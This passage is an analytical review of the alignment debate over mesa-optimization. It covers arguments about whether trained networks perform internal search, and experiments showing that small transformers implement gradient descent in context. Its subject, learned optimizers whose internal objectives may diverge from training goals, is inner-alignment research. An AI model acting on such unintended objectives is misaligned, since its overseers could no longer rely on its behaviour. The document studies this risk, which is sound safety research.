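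Demski tried several sharper versions of the distinction between selection and control, rejected them, and never claimed to have found the one true version. Perfect feedback doesn't separate the two, because gradient descent, a form of selection, works with noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Optimizing in advance rather than as events unfold doesn't separate them either, because natural selection optimizes as events unfold. By the end of the post, Demski suspected that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system. A later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, proposed that the most useful definition of "mesa-optimizer" would not require explicit search.

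The distinction also makes it harder to count the best-known supposed examples as mesa-optimization. A training run of ten thousand gradient steps produces ten thousand candidates, whereas a transformer that performs a single step of gradient descent on its prompt, like the one Zheng and colleagues analysed, adjusts one starting guess and uses the result. It reduces an identifiable error function, as a thermostat arguably does, but it hardly compares any candidates.

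### The cost of running a search

The 2019 paper argued that a bias toward simple models should favour search because search is compact. In 2022 Ivan Vendrov objected that search, though short to describe, takes a lot of computation to run, and that gradient descent favours models that need less computation.

A program's complexity is usually measured by its length in some programming language, ignoring how long it takes to run. A short program that tries every possible answer therefore counts as simple even if it would take far too long to finish. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, so search comes naturally to them. Gradient descent instead works with a network whose size engineers fix in advance, which limits how many steps the network can take in sequence, how much arithmetic it can do in each and how much it can store. In Vendrov's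 illustration, a network gets at most 50 steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each. Training favors whatever works best within those limits.

In chess, with about 30 legal moves in each position, looking ahead three moves means considering about 27,000 lines of play. A network that used its limited computation to search them would have less left for evaluating the current position, and evaluating it well might win more games. So Vendrov expected trained networks to contain large bundles of heuristics.

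Hubinger and colleagues had accepted much of this for the systems of their day. Because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it, they expected most models to end up as networks of highly tuned heuristics. But they thought that relying on heuristics was already failing in chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs had a search algorithm built in. The disagreement was about how far this exception extends beyond those games.

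Vendrov allowed several exceptions too. Randomized mazes have few regularities to exploit as shortcuts, so a network loses little by searching. Sokoban is arguably similar, because its levels vary hugely and mistakes can be irreversible, so a network that searched there would not refute the general claim. Vendrov also limited the argument to search, and accepted that gradient descent might well produce controllers that represent a desired outcome. Finally, future training methods might favor short descriptions, much as evolution had to fit the instructions for a brain into a genome. The 2019 paper had made the same comparison, noting that gradient descent sets each weight directly and so has no such limit.

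John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that people like Vendrov were picturing a particularly bad way to search, in which a system generates complete plans and throws away the poor ones. Somebody planning a grocery trip with a tight calendar and stores everywhere instead finds a free hour first, then picks a store near where they will be. If they are buying frozen food, an hour at the end of the day is better because the food has to get home quickly. Each step rules out many plans without examining each one.

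Wentworth then explained how such a procedure could be both general and efficient. One method is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve what remains and use the solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, for example, a solver can ignore the walls when measuring the distance to the exit, and first explore directions that shorten it. The method works on many problems, so a network wouldn't need to learn separate heuristics for each goal. Search also breaks problems into smaller problems of the same type. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle contains a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and one procedure can find both if it accepts any destination. Wentworth expected training to favour such a reusable procedure because it is compact.

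In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov partly changed position, calling general methods for producing heuristics a strong argument and reporting a substantial shift toward expecting efficient internal search, despite the computation it requires. But Vendrov thought the point about smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same procedure repeatedly. Vendrov also still rejected the argument from compactness, because gradient descent as people normally use it favours small weights, which need not mean a short program. And if most of a model's parameters were free to vary, as Wentworth's version of the argument suggested, Vendrov thought engineers should have been able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred, but reported that they had managed about a factor of two before performance collapsed. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that a factor of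 two already leaves half the directions free, and had some unpublished mathematics suggesting that small weights and simplicity might be nearly equivalent. Vendrov agreed that a proof of this would matter a great deal.

Wentworth's reply makes internal search more plausible, but partly by redefining it. For Wentworth, a general-purpose search is anything that takes a problem from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it. An observer evaluates candidate plans to check that the procedure works, but the procedure itself may do very little evaluation. The 2019 definition requires the system itself to evaluate candidates. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the same post, noted that Wentworth's version might also cover solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix, which involves no weighing of alternatives. Least squares is the standard task for studying in-context learning, so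 the same transformer, computing the exact answer directly, might count as searching under Wentworth's definition but not under Vendrov's.

The broader definition does suggest an experiment. If a network contains a search procedure that accepts different goals, it should plan competently for a new goal when researchers replace the old one. Wentworth proposed replacing the goal as a way to align AI systems, but it would be at least as useful for testing whether a network contains such a procedure.

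### Loops and single-use weights

*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished post from around early 2025, makes a more mechanical argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, often compares the training of AI systems to human evolution. The post replies that evolution had an advantage that gradient descent lacks. It argues that optimization requires a loop, in which a system produces a candidate, evaluates it and repeats. Loops arise easily in biology because genes build physical objects that persist. A neuron fires repeatedly, so one mutation can introduce a structure that keeps acting for a lifetime.

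A transformer uses each weight only once during a forward pass, so running a loop ten times requires ten copies of the same machinery in different layers. The author thought it would be an enormous coincidence for gradient descent to build them all, because a copy may be useless until the others are in place. Needing separate copies would also undermine the 2019 argument from compactness, since a loop that takes two lines of code takes many layers in a network. The author exempted recurrent networks because they reuse their weights.

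The post overstates part of this argument by describing gradient descent as adjusting one parameter at a time. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters at each step, but it calculates each adjustment as if the other parameters were fixed, so the reachability problem from the 2019 paper remains.

Before finishing the post, the author found a paper reporting that transformers learn something like gradient descent internally. The paper seemed to directly refute the post's argument, so the author published the draft with an admission of defeat and advised readers to do a proper literature review. One commenter suggested that the argument failed because a self-attention layer is already close to a single step of gradient descent, so each layer has very little to learn before it can contribute one. If one step reduces the error, training will reinforce it even before other layers do anything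 similar.

The author then changed sides again. Another commenter had recommended *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a sceptical review of two papers on the subject, and the author said that a post about the paper in question had helped prompt the reversal. The author now thought that finding an odd variant of gradient descent in a simplified one-layer transformer, trained on very particular problems, did not show that looping algorithms in general are easy to learn. This slightly understates the evidence, because von Oswald and colleagues also trained transformers with several layers, but the point about scope is reasonable. Self-attention happens to suit gradient descent on a regression problem, and there is no reason to assume that it suits tree search equally well.

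Arguments about what gradient descent can and can't find often go on indefinitely because nothing would settle them, but this one included a claim about trained networks that an experiment could contradict. Its author conceded, treating the experiment as decisive, and then retracted the concession because of what the experiment had measured. The concept of mesa-optimization deserves some credit for this, or at least the people arguing about it do, since the experiment was relevant only because both sides had said what sort of algorithm they meant.

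The argument also covers only a single forward pass. One commenter pointed out that language models now write long chains of reasoning, and that each new word takes another pass through the same weights. The author agreed that such a model can list several ideas, rank them and choose one, but considered this different from an optimization algorithm hidden inside the network. This kind of search is easier to study because much of it is in plain text.

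### Optimization by degrees

Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, took a position between the 2019 paper and its critics. They argued that trained networks do optimize, but gradually and messily, through heuristics that use parts of search algorithms. They had expected a mesa-optimizer to contain a tidy algorithm such as Monte Carlo tree search, which leading Go programs use to explore possible moves.

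Hobbhahn and Peigné's main analogy is a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time for a proper search and relies on heuristics shaped by years of searching, so the move approximates what a search would have found. They thought that a network's forward pass might work in a similar way.

Several of their reasons resemble Vendrov's. A network with *n* layers that performed *n* steps of tree search would probably play worse than one that used the same layers for heuristics. Repeating an algorithm across layers also wastes space, especially since networks can represent several things at once in the same activations. But they also described features of transformers that help with something like search. Attention narrows many options to a few, later layers can do calculations on those, and the network carries its intermediate results from layer to layer.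 This would be enough for a shallow search with different heuristics at different depths. They added that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, still played very well with its tree search switched off. They did not treat this as evidence of mesa-optimization, because its network might simulate moves or might just have excellent heuristics.

Hobbhahn and Peigné also showed that the 2019 definition can be too loose. An attention layer scans many inputs and weights them by a score, so it technically searches a space of options for high-scoring ones. Few people would want to call every transformer a mesa-optimizer for that reason. A related post, *Searching for Search*, had already concluded that nobody really knew what "search" meant beyond the textbook algorithms.

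If optimization comes in degrees, it makes little sense to ask whether a model is a mesa-optimizer. Hobbhahn and Peigné expected GPT-2 to do a little mesa-optimization, GPT-3 slightly more, and GPT-4 more still. They found this encouraging because researchers could measure the trend before it became dangerous. But they also thought that a general-purpose detector for optimization would probably never work, and that findings from toy models might not transfer to large ones.

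Unlike most contributors to this debate, they made predictions that they called falsifiable:

- Networks trained on small optimization problems, such as the knapsack problem, will not rediscover the standard recursive or dynamic-programming solutions. They will use heuristics that share some features with those methods.
- The same will be true of networks trained to solve mazes or play chess.
- General-purpose language models such as GPT-3 will not call on an internal optimizer when they play chess. Most of their decisions will come from refined heuristics learned from the training data.
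- A language model will use different internal circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, even though Monte Carlo tree search could handle both games.

The predictions about mazes and chess are less falsifiable than they look. If researchers found a chess network that represents its own move two turns ahead and uses this information, a supporter of the clean definition could call it search, and Hobbhahn and Peigné could call it a heuristic with a component of search. Research on Sokoban and chess networks has run into this ambiguity. The knapsack prediction is more falsifiable because the algorithm it rules out involves specific numbers that a probe could look for.

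### The knapsack prediction

In a knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10. Item A weighs 6 and is worth 9, while items B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 7. A natural heuristic is to take the item with the most value per unit of weight, then the next best that fits, and so on. It picks A, and then nothing else fits, so the total value is 9. The best choice is B and C, with a total value of 14.

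Dynamic programming always finds the best choice by solving smaller versions of the problem and storing the answers. Let *V(i, c)* be the highest value available from the first *i* items with a limit of *c*. If item *i* has weight *wᵢ* and value *vᵢ*, and fits within the limit, then

$$V(i, c) = \max\{\,V(i-1, c),\; V(i-1, c - w_i) + v_i\,\}.$$

The first option leaves the item out and the second packs it. In the example, the last step compares *V*(2, 10) = 9, the best total without C, with *V*(2, 5) + 7 = 14, the best total with it. A network that used this method should represent intermediate values such as *V*(2, 5) = 7 somewhere in its activations, while one that ranked items by value per unit of weight would not need to.

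A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted the opposite, that a network with more layers than the largest weight in the problem would learn dynamic programming. In a reply, evidently one of the post's authors conceded that this result would change their view of mesa-optimization "quite a bit". They had already trained some small networks on optimization tasks but hadn't found time to interpret them.

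Later work on knapsack problems does not settle the disagreement. *KNARsack* (2025) trained a neural network to carry out the dynamic-programming method by showing it the table of intermediate values. One model learned to fill in the table row by row, and a second learned to read the chosen items off it. This shows that a network can learn the method from explicit instruction, but does not show that it would discover the method without it. *KNARsack* also reports an earlier attempt to train a single model for both stages, abandoned because training was too unstable, which might be a small point in favour of Hobbhahn and Peigné. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) found that language models' performance on knapsack and other hard problems depends on how the problem is presented. That is roughly what one would expect from a collection of context-dependent heuristics, but a model with a good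 internal solver could also fail if it misread the question.

Nobody appears to have published a proper test, which would involve training a network only on problems and their solutions, probing its activations for the intermediate values, and then checking whether editing those values changes which items the network packs.

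## Gradient descent inside small transformers

Researchers have come much closer to a proper test with least-squares regression than with knapsack problems. They worked out which parameters a transformer would need to run gradient descent, and compared them with the parameters that training produced. The algebra is short for a single attention layer.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

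A self-attention layer updates each position in the prompt using information from the other positions. For every position it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. To update a position, the layer multiplies that position's query with every key to get scores, then adds up the values, each weighted by its score. An ordinary transformer first passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Linear self-attention uses the raw scores.

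Suppose the prompt contains example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and one further input $x$ whose $y$ is missing. Fitting the rule $y = wx$ by least squares means choosing $w$ to minimize

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2.$$

One step of gradient descent from a starting weight $w_0$, with step size $\eta$, gives

$$w_1 = w_0 + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w_0 x_i)\,x_i,$$

so the prediction for the new input is

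$$w_1 x = w_0 x + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w_0 x_i)\,(x_i x).$$

The sum in the last line is linear self-attention. Each $x_i$ is a key, the new input $x$ is the query, and the starting model's error on each example is the value. The step size is a constant that the layer's parameters can supply. If the inputs are lists of numbers, $x_i x$ becomes an inner product and the rest stays the same.

For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1. Gradient descent computes 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, multiplies by 0.1 to get a weight of 1, and predicts 3. Attention gets there differently:

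| Example | Key | Value | Score (key × 3) | Value × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The last column adds up to 30, and 0.1 × 30 is 3. Both methods fall short of the exact answer, 6, because one step covers only half the distance to it. The attention layer goes straight from the examples to the prediction without computing the weight 1.

With the same keys and values, softmax attention would instead turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95 and return about 3.9. Because this output is a weighted average of the two values, it could never exceed the larger one, 4, without later rescaling.

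Each additional layer can take another step, but it needs the errors that remain after the previous one. In their 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues solved this by having each layer change the data instead of a weight. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, the sceptical review mentioned earlier, describes this trick as the core of the paper. Each layer subtracts from the $y$ value at every position the prediction that the latest weight change would make there. The missing $y$ starts at 0 and is updated the same way, so it ends up as the prediction with its sign reversed.

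| | Remaining error, example 1 | Remaining error, example 2 | Entry for the new input | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 layer | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| After 2 layers | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| After 3 layers | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

This suits a transformer, whose layers work by making small updates to the activations at each position.

### The regression experiments of 2022

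The algebra shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems. Each training prompt contained ten input-output pairs that followed a new, randomly drawn linear rule, plus one input whose output the model had to predict.

With one layer of linear self-attention, the trained parameters matched the construction, and the network behaved like a linear model that had taken one gradient step. According to *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, both models' errors settled at about 0.20 and stayed equal to each other when the prompt contained 5, 20, 35 or 50 pairs instead of 10, or inputs larger than any in training. The most informative comparison was of the models' sensitivities, meaning how much each prediction changes when the input changes slightly.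 Their cosine similarity reached 1, which for linear models means they are the same up to a scaling factor. The review's author accepted this result but little else in the case for in-context gradient descent.

The reviewer objected that a linear transformer is just a matrix multiplication, so once one gradient step can be written that way, it is almost a given that the layer can represent it. This understates what the layer does. It multiplies the examples in the prompt by one another, so "linear" attention is not linear in the prompt, as Zheng and colleagues point out. But the reviewer was right that one linear layer can implement few algorithms, and later theory confirmed this.

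Deeper models were less tidy. Von Oswald and colleagues trained some networks that applied the same layer repeatedly and others whose layers had separate parameters. Both generally made better predictions than the same number of plain gradient steps, and their sensitivities no longer matched those of gradient descent. The researchers then found a variant that did match, which they named GD++. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer of GD++ transforms the inputs:

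$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\,x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs and $\gamma$ is one extra number to tune.

The transformation rescales the data so that the error surface curves more evenly. Suppose the surface has a curvature of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. A step size of 0.25 removes all the error in the first direction but only a quarter of it in the second, and a much larger step would overshoot in the first. With $\gamma$ = 0.1, GD++ shrinks the inputs by a factor of 0.6 in the first direction and 0.9 in the second. The curvatures become 1.44 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, and the next step can make good progress in both directions.

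The reviewer found GD++ suspicious because it was not a standard method, gave the researchers something extra to adjust, and appeared only after plain gradient descent had failed to fit. That is a reasonable worry about any explanation chosen after seeing the data. But one extra parameter gives little room to adjust the fit, and GD++ later appeared in a mathematical analysis of the training loss, which is better support than the original fit.

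The match also weakened as the models became more realistic. A single softmax layer did not reproduce a gradient step, and even the closest softmax model fell slightly short of a similarity of 1, according to the review. Networks that also had ordinary nonlinear layers behaved roughly as if they first transformed the inputs and then took one gradient step on the result, but this match was also incomplete.

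### Predicting the next element of a sequence

The 2022 networks were trained on regression problems and received each $x$ and $y$ already packaged together. In 2023 von Oswald and colleagues removed both forms of help. Their models received one observation at a time and predicted the next. In the simplest version, each observation was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus a little noise. Each sequence used a new random orthogonal matrix, which in two dimensions is a rotation or a reflection. In harder versions, the model received only part of the underlying state, or a nonlinear function transformed the state at each step.

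A one-layer linear network still needed to receive the observations in pairs, but it then learned the one-step algorithm almost exactly. For full transformers, which had to form the pairs themselves, von Oswald and colleagues relied on three kinds of evidence.

The probes described earlier tested whether early layers pair up neighbouring observations. At position 50, a linear probe could recover observation 49 almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer, but did much worse on older observations, as the theory predicts. When the model saw only part of the state, the theory predicted that it would need several past observations, and the probe could recover observations 46 to 49. These results are good evidence because the theory made a different prediction for each task and the network matched both.

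Von Oswald and colleagues also trained probes to predict the next observation from each layer's activations, and the probes became more accurate with depth and with sequence length. This is consistent with a network taking successive gradient steps, but it is weak evidence by itself. In the discussion of similar results for language models under *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, the reviewer argued that probes trained separately for each layer should become more accurate with depth in any network, because later layers contain more useful features whatever the algorithm.

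A more specific probe addressed a complication in the theory, which is that these transformers can only look backwards along the sequence. Stacking the one-step construction under that restriction gives a biased and slower algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore proposed another design, in which the layers first transform the current input and a single gradient step at the end produces the prediction. In the regression example, the layers would gradually rescale the input 3 to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, approaching 3 divided by the curvature of 5. Multiplying each by the sum 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 gives 3, 4.5 and 5.25, the same predictions as repeated gradient steps. Because the two algorithms can agree on every output, researchers can only distinguish them by examining the intermediate activations.

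The researchers also probed for the transformed inputs, and accuracy again rose with depth. They concluded that training had produced a hybrid algorithm that both reduces the prediction error and improves the conditioning of the problem. They compared the prediction errors of 3-layer and 7-layer transformers with those of 3 and 7 steps of their proposed algorithm, and the curves nearly coincided as the sequence grew longer. They had tuned the algorithm to predict well rather than to imitate the network, which makes the agreement more impressive.

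Von Oswald and colleagues had less conclusive results when they tried to describe the parameters of deep networks. The parameters of a six-layer linear model were so regular that 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy. But the researchers found the resulting formula convoluted and could not connect it exactly to their construction, so they turned to probes. The evidence for deeper models is mostly about what probes can decode from them and how well the models predict, whereas the one-layer result describes the parameters themselves.

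The theory assumes attention without softmax. To test it on transformers trained with softmax, the researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing any layer except the first, which does the copying, had little effect on accuracy. The experiment also counts against the rival explanation that the model finds the most similar earlier observation and repeats whatever followed it. This retrieval needs softmax to pick out the best match, and its error should grow rapidly with the number of dimensions, whereas the error of least squares hardly grows.

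The remaining evidence came from testing the networks on a task they had not been trained for. Von Oswald and colleagues took transformers trained on sequences and gave them a series of regression examples, each input followed by its answer. The models' predictions improved as the number of examples grew, with no change to their parameters.

They also made a mistake that would be expected of a network that pairs up every two neighbours. Such a network pairs each answer with the next example's input, although the two are unrelated. Written in a row, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) become 1, 2, 2, 4, which contains the correct pairs 1→2 and 2→4 but also the false pair 2→2. The least-squares weight for all three pairs is 14/9, about 1.6, instead of 2. In the experiments, predictions got worse before they improved, and so did those of an ordinary least-squares program given the same neighbouring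 pairs. When the researchers trained a separator to place between examples, without changing the rest of the network, accuracy improved considerably. The error supports the proposed mechanism more strongly than the improvement with more examples does, because many algorithms would improve with more examples but few would make this error.

### What training provably finds

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, asked which parameters give the lowest possible training loss on random regression problems. For one layer of linear self-attention and normally distributed inputs, they proved that the best parameters carry out one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, in which each direction has its own step size. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$ and the prompt contains $n$ examples,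 the best step size in that direction is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

With ten examples and two directions whose variances are 4 and 1, the step sizes are about 0.20 and 0.63. With unlimited examples they would be 0.25 and 1, exactly compensating for the difference in variance. Training therefore produces smaller steps when examples are scarce, much as a statistician would adjust an estimate more cautiously with less data. If the variance is the same in every direction, the step sizes are also the same, and the formula reduces to the plain gradient step of the 2022 construction.

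The one-layer network in the 2022 result learned a gradient step because, at least for data like these, no layer of that kind can do better. The network's match with gradient descent confirms that training succeeded, but it does not show that training tends to produce gradient descent rather than other good algorithms, since the layer had no other good algorithm available.

Ahn and colleagues could prove less about deeper networks. With some restrictions on the parameters, they found *critical points* of the training loss, where the gradient is zero or arbitrarily close to zero. At one family of these points, each layer takes a preconditioned gradient step. At another, found under looser restrictions, the layers also transform the inputs, and the algorithm is GD++ when the inputs have equal variance in all directions. A critical point need not be the best solution or one that training reaches,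 and Ahn and colleagues showed that several can exist. But when they trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional problems, the parameters converged to the predicted form and the loss came close to zero. In their experiments with unequal variances, the parameters stayed far from those that implement plain gradient descent.

Zheng and colleagues studied where training ends up on the sequence-prediction task, not just where the loss is lowest. They used one linear layer and sequences in which a fixed diagonal matrix multiplies each element to produce the next. Their proof that the trained layer performs one plain gradient step needs two assumptions. The first is the condition on the first element described earlier, under which certain averages are zero. The second is that the parameters that matter start at zero, apart from two blocks that are multiples of the identity matrix. Together,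 these assumptions keep the gradient at zero for everything except two numbers, *a* and *b*. Only their product affects the prediction, so training amounts to finding the best step size.

The resulting algorithm can be surprisingly bad. If the first element comes from a normal distribution with mean zero, the trained network's predictions average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence. The reason is that the network has one step size for all sequences. In this set-up each coordinate keeps the same magnitude throughout a sequence, and with a long sequence the network predicts the right answer multiplied by $ab\,x^2$, where $x$ is that magnitude. It would need $ab = 1/x^2$, which differs between sequences. Training settles on the average of $x^4$ divided by the average of $x^6$, and for a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ this is

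$$\frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}.$$

Because $x^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, the prediction averages one fifth of the true value. Sequences with large values dominate the squared error, so training produces a step size small enough not to overshoot on them. Zheng and colleagues got the same ratio in simulations and proved that the network does learn the task if every sequence starts with the same magnitude in a single coordinate.

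Zheng and colleagues' proof that training does not generally end at a plain gradient step covers one case, in which every sequence starts with a list of ones. In simulations of that case, the parameters resembled the construction but had extra nonzero entries. Zheng and colleagues suspected that these parameters implement a preconditioned gradient step, of the kind Ahn and colleagues had found for regression. If they are right, the network still uses gradients, but does not take a plain gradient descent step.

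Zheng and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that attention models with many layers can perform higher-order methods such as Newton's, which are faster than gradient descent. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, so in the regression example it would move the weight by 10/5 = 2 and predict 6 after one step. With many dimensions, the division becomes a matrix inversion, which a network would have to approximate over several layers. The transformed inputs in the 2023 paper are a version of the same idea. In 2025, Dragutinović and colleagues extended the analysis to softmax attention and classification, and again found a form of gradient descent. This form uses a nonlinear measure of similarity between inputs and a step size that adapts to the prompt.

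The theory therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the 2022 paper's title. Small transformers trained on these tasks learn to reduce a squared error over the examples in their prompt, using a method suited to the data, which is plain gradient descent only in special cases.

### Whether one gradient step is a search

Hubinger and colleagues counted learning algorithms as optimizers, so a network that really ran gradient descent on its prompt would count as searching, even though gradient descent never lists several candidates and picks one.

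A single step is much harder to call a search, because it only adjusts one starting guess. Nothing in the computation depends on whether the new weight is better than the old one, so the network can't correct a step that is too large. For instance, if we double all the numbers in the two example pairs, the correct prediction is still 6, but the layer with step size 0.1 returns 12. The step moves the weight past its best value, 2, to 4, which is as far from 2 as the starting guess was.

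The case for calling the computation a search is stronger for networks with several layers. In the three-layer example, the implied weight goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and each step depends on the errors left by the previous one. This is a short local search with a fixed number of steps and no check on when to stop. But the alternative algorithm in the 2023 paper reaches the same three predictions by transforming the input, without producing a sequence of improving models. The probes found signs of both algorithms in trained transformers. So even for toy problems, whether the network searches depends on details of its intermediate layers that the experiments only partly settled.

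### Whether the network represents the objective

Readers on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, disagreed about whether the 2022 paper's trained transformers were mesa-optimizers. In the comments on a short summary posted there, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a user called davidad considered the result strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought that calling such a network an optimizer was "vacuous".

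Nostalgebraist distinguished a program that takes a function and works out its derivative from one that computes a fixed formula that happens to be the derivative of something. The trained transformer is the second kind. It multiplies errors by inputs and adds up the results, which somebody who knows calculus can recognize as the gradient of a squared error. To minimize absolute error instead, the network would need different parameters. In the worked example, a gradient step on absolute error would use only the sign of each error, giving a weight of 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3 and a prediction of 0.9. Nostalgebraist argued that if a system counts as an optimizer without being able to change its objective, then every program is one, because every program's behavior maximizes some function.

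The last step goes too far because the squared-error description, unlike an objective invented to fit a program's behaviour, made predictions that could have failed. It correctly implied how the one-layer network would behave with 50 examples after training on ten, and in the 2023 experiments it explained a specific mistake on a new task. Nostalgebraist also accepted that it is meaningful to say the network implements gradient descent on squared error, provided nobody takes this to mean that the network contains a general gradient-descent procedure with squared error plugged in.

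The narrower point is correct, though, and it matters because the 2019 definition requires the system to represent its objective *explicitly*. In the layer-by-layer example, the activations contain the remaining errors, which are 2 and 4, then 1 and 2, then 0.5 and 1. They do not need to contain the loss computed from these errors, which falls from 10 to 2.5 to 0.625. The rule for reducing the loss is built into the network's parameters, but the network need not represent anywhere how good a given weight is. It therefore represents its objective explicitly only on a generous reading of that word.

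The summary's author thought it sensible to require that an optimizer be able to change its objective, but wondered where to draw the line. A transformer might switch between three error measures depending on the prompt, or researchers might switch its error measure by editing one parameter. The author asked how much of the circuit they could change before it became a different circuit, and doubted that there would be a clear cutoff. These small transformers are at one end of that range of cases, since the examples in the prompt change which errors they reduce but never what counts as an error.

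Some commenters were more concerned with danger than with the definition. One argued that most of the worry about mesa-optimizers concerns systems that evaluate the real-world consequences of their actions, which fitting a line to some numbers does not involve. The summary's author replied that the 2019 definition has no such requirement, and that adding one would exclude ordinary gradient descent. Another commenter usefully separated two arguments. The experiments undermine the argument that any internal optimization algorithm would be too inefficient or too hard to find for training to be likely to produce it. They do not affect the argument that training will favour internal objectives about accurate prediction over objectives about the world.

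The 2022 paper's first author also joined the discussion and agreed that the claim to understand how these transformers work applied only to self-attention-only models and the paper's simple problems. By then, the author was looking for a way to test the hypothesis in pretrained models, where the evidence is much more doubtful.

### Training on the task of learning

A separate difficulty is that the researchers in the 2022 experiments trained the networks to learn, which Hubinger and colleagues' distinction classes as meta-learning rather than mesa-optimization. A transformer trained only on regression problems, each with a new rule, can succeed only by fitting the rule to the examples, so it would be odd to call the resulting optimizer unintended.

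That line is somewhat blurry, because the 2019 paper also called the 2016 meta-learning experiments the closest research to producing mesa-optimizers. The 2022 training objective rewarded only accurate predictions, and gradient descent was one way to make them. By that standard, the 2022 networks are at least borderline cases. But they provide little evidence about whether optimizers will appear when developers are trying to build something else, which was the question behind the definition.

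The 2023 design partly answers this, because its networks were trained only to predict what comes next. Pairing observations helps with that task, but the networks had to learn to do it.

However, von Oswald and colleagues designed the data so that a model could do well only by learning from each sequence. Every sequence had its own matrix, which the model had to infer from the observations so far. They say they did this to rule out memorization and to imitate the variety of real training data. In the simplest version of the task, the statistically best estimate of the matrix is the least-squares solution. The model was no longer explicitly trained on regression problems, but the data still in effect consisted of them. The experiments therefore show that a transformer can find a least-squares algorithm without labelled examples when solving a least-squares problem is the best way to predict.

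Von Oswald and colleagues presented their result as a concrete toy model of mesa-optimization that complements the theoretical work of 2019, and wrote that characterizing the phenomenon outside their controlled setting would take more research. That assessment is about right. A harder test would use data such as ordinary text, where fitting a model to the prompt competes with many other ways to predict the next element, including recalling memorized facts, copying and using simple statistical patterns.

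## Whether pretrained language models learn in context this way

Language models are trained on ordinary text, which contains few regression problems, yet they do better at a task when their prompt includes examples of it. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that research on this ability had failed to distinguish two claims. One is that, for a given task, a transformer's parameters can be set so that it performs gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. The other is that ordinary pretraining produces such parameters, and that the resulting model learns any well-defined task this way.

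The attention construction and the regression experiments are evidence that such parameters exist. They provide much less evidence about what pretraining produces, because researchers trained the 2022 networks specifically to learn from examples.

The tasks are also different. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* gives the example of a prompt that lists countries with their capitals and ends with Germany. The model already learned in pretraining that the answer is Berlin, and the examples only show which question to answer. In a regression problem, by contrast, the prompt contains everything needed to work out the rule. It isn't obvious what error gradient descent would reduce in the capitals case.

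Shen and colleagues admit that their version of the pretraining claim, which covers every model and every task, may be too strong. A single counterexample would refute it, but some pretrained models might still learn some tasks by gradient descent.

### The case for implicit finetuning

The main argument that pretrained models learn this way comes from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*. They proposed that examples in a prompt affect a language model much as finetuning does. Finetuning means training a pretrained model further on examples of a particular task.

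Their argument starts from the same match between a gradient step and linear attention, in which the errors serve as values, and runs it backwards. If an attention head has no softmax, its output for a query $q$ is

$$W_{\text{ZSL}}\,q + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)\,(W_K x'_i)^{\top} q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q,$$

where $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ comes from the text of the question and the sum runs over the words $x'_i$ in the examples. They call the values $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients" and conclude that the examples update the model.

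However, nothing in this formula requires the values to be errors. Suppose a head works with single numbers, and two example words have keys 1 and 2 and values 5 and −3. The "update" is 5 × 1 − 3 × 2 = −1. Any other values would also have given an update, including those of a network with random parameters. The forum review made the same objection, and compared the argument to calling a rock in a pipe a utility optimizer because it reduces the flow of water. The formula lacks an objective, which is the most important part of the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer.

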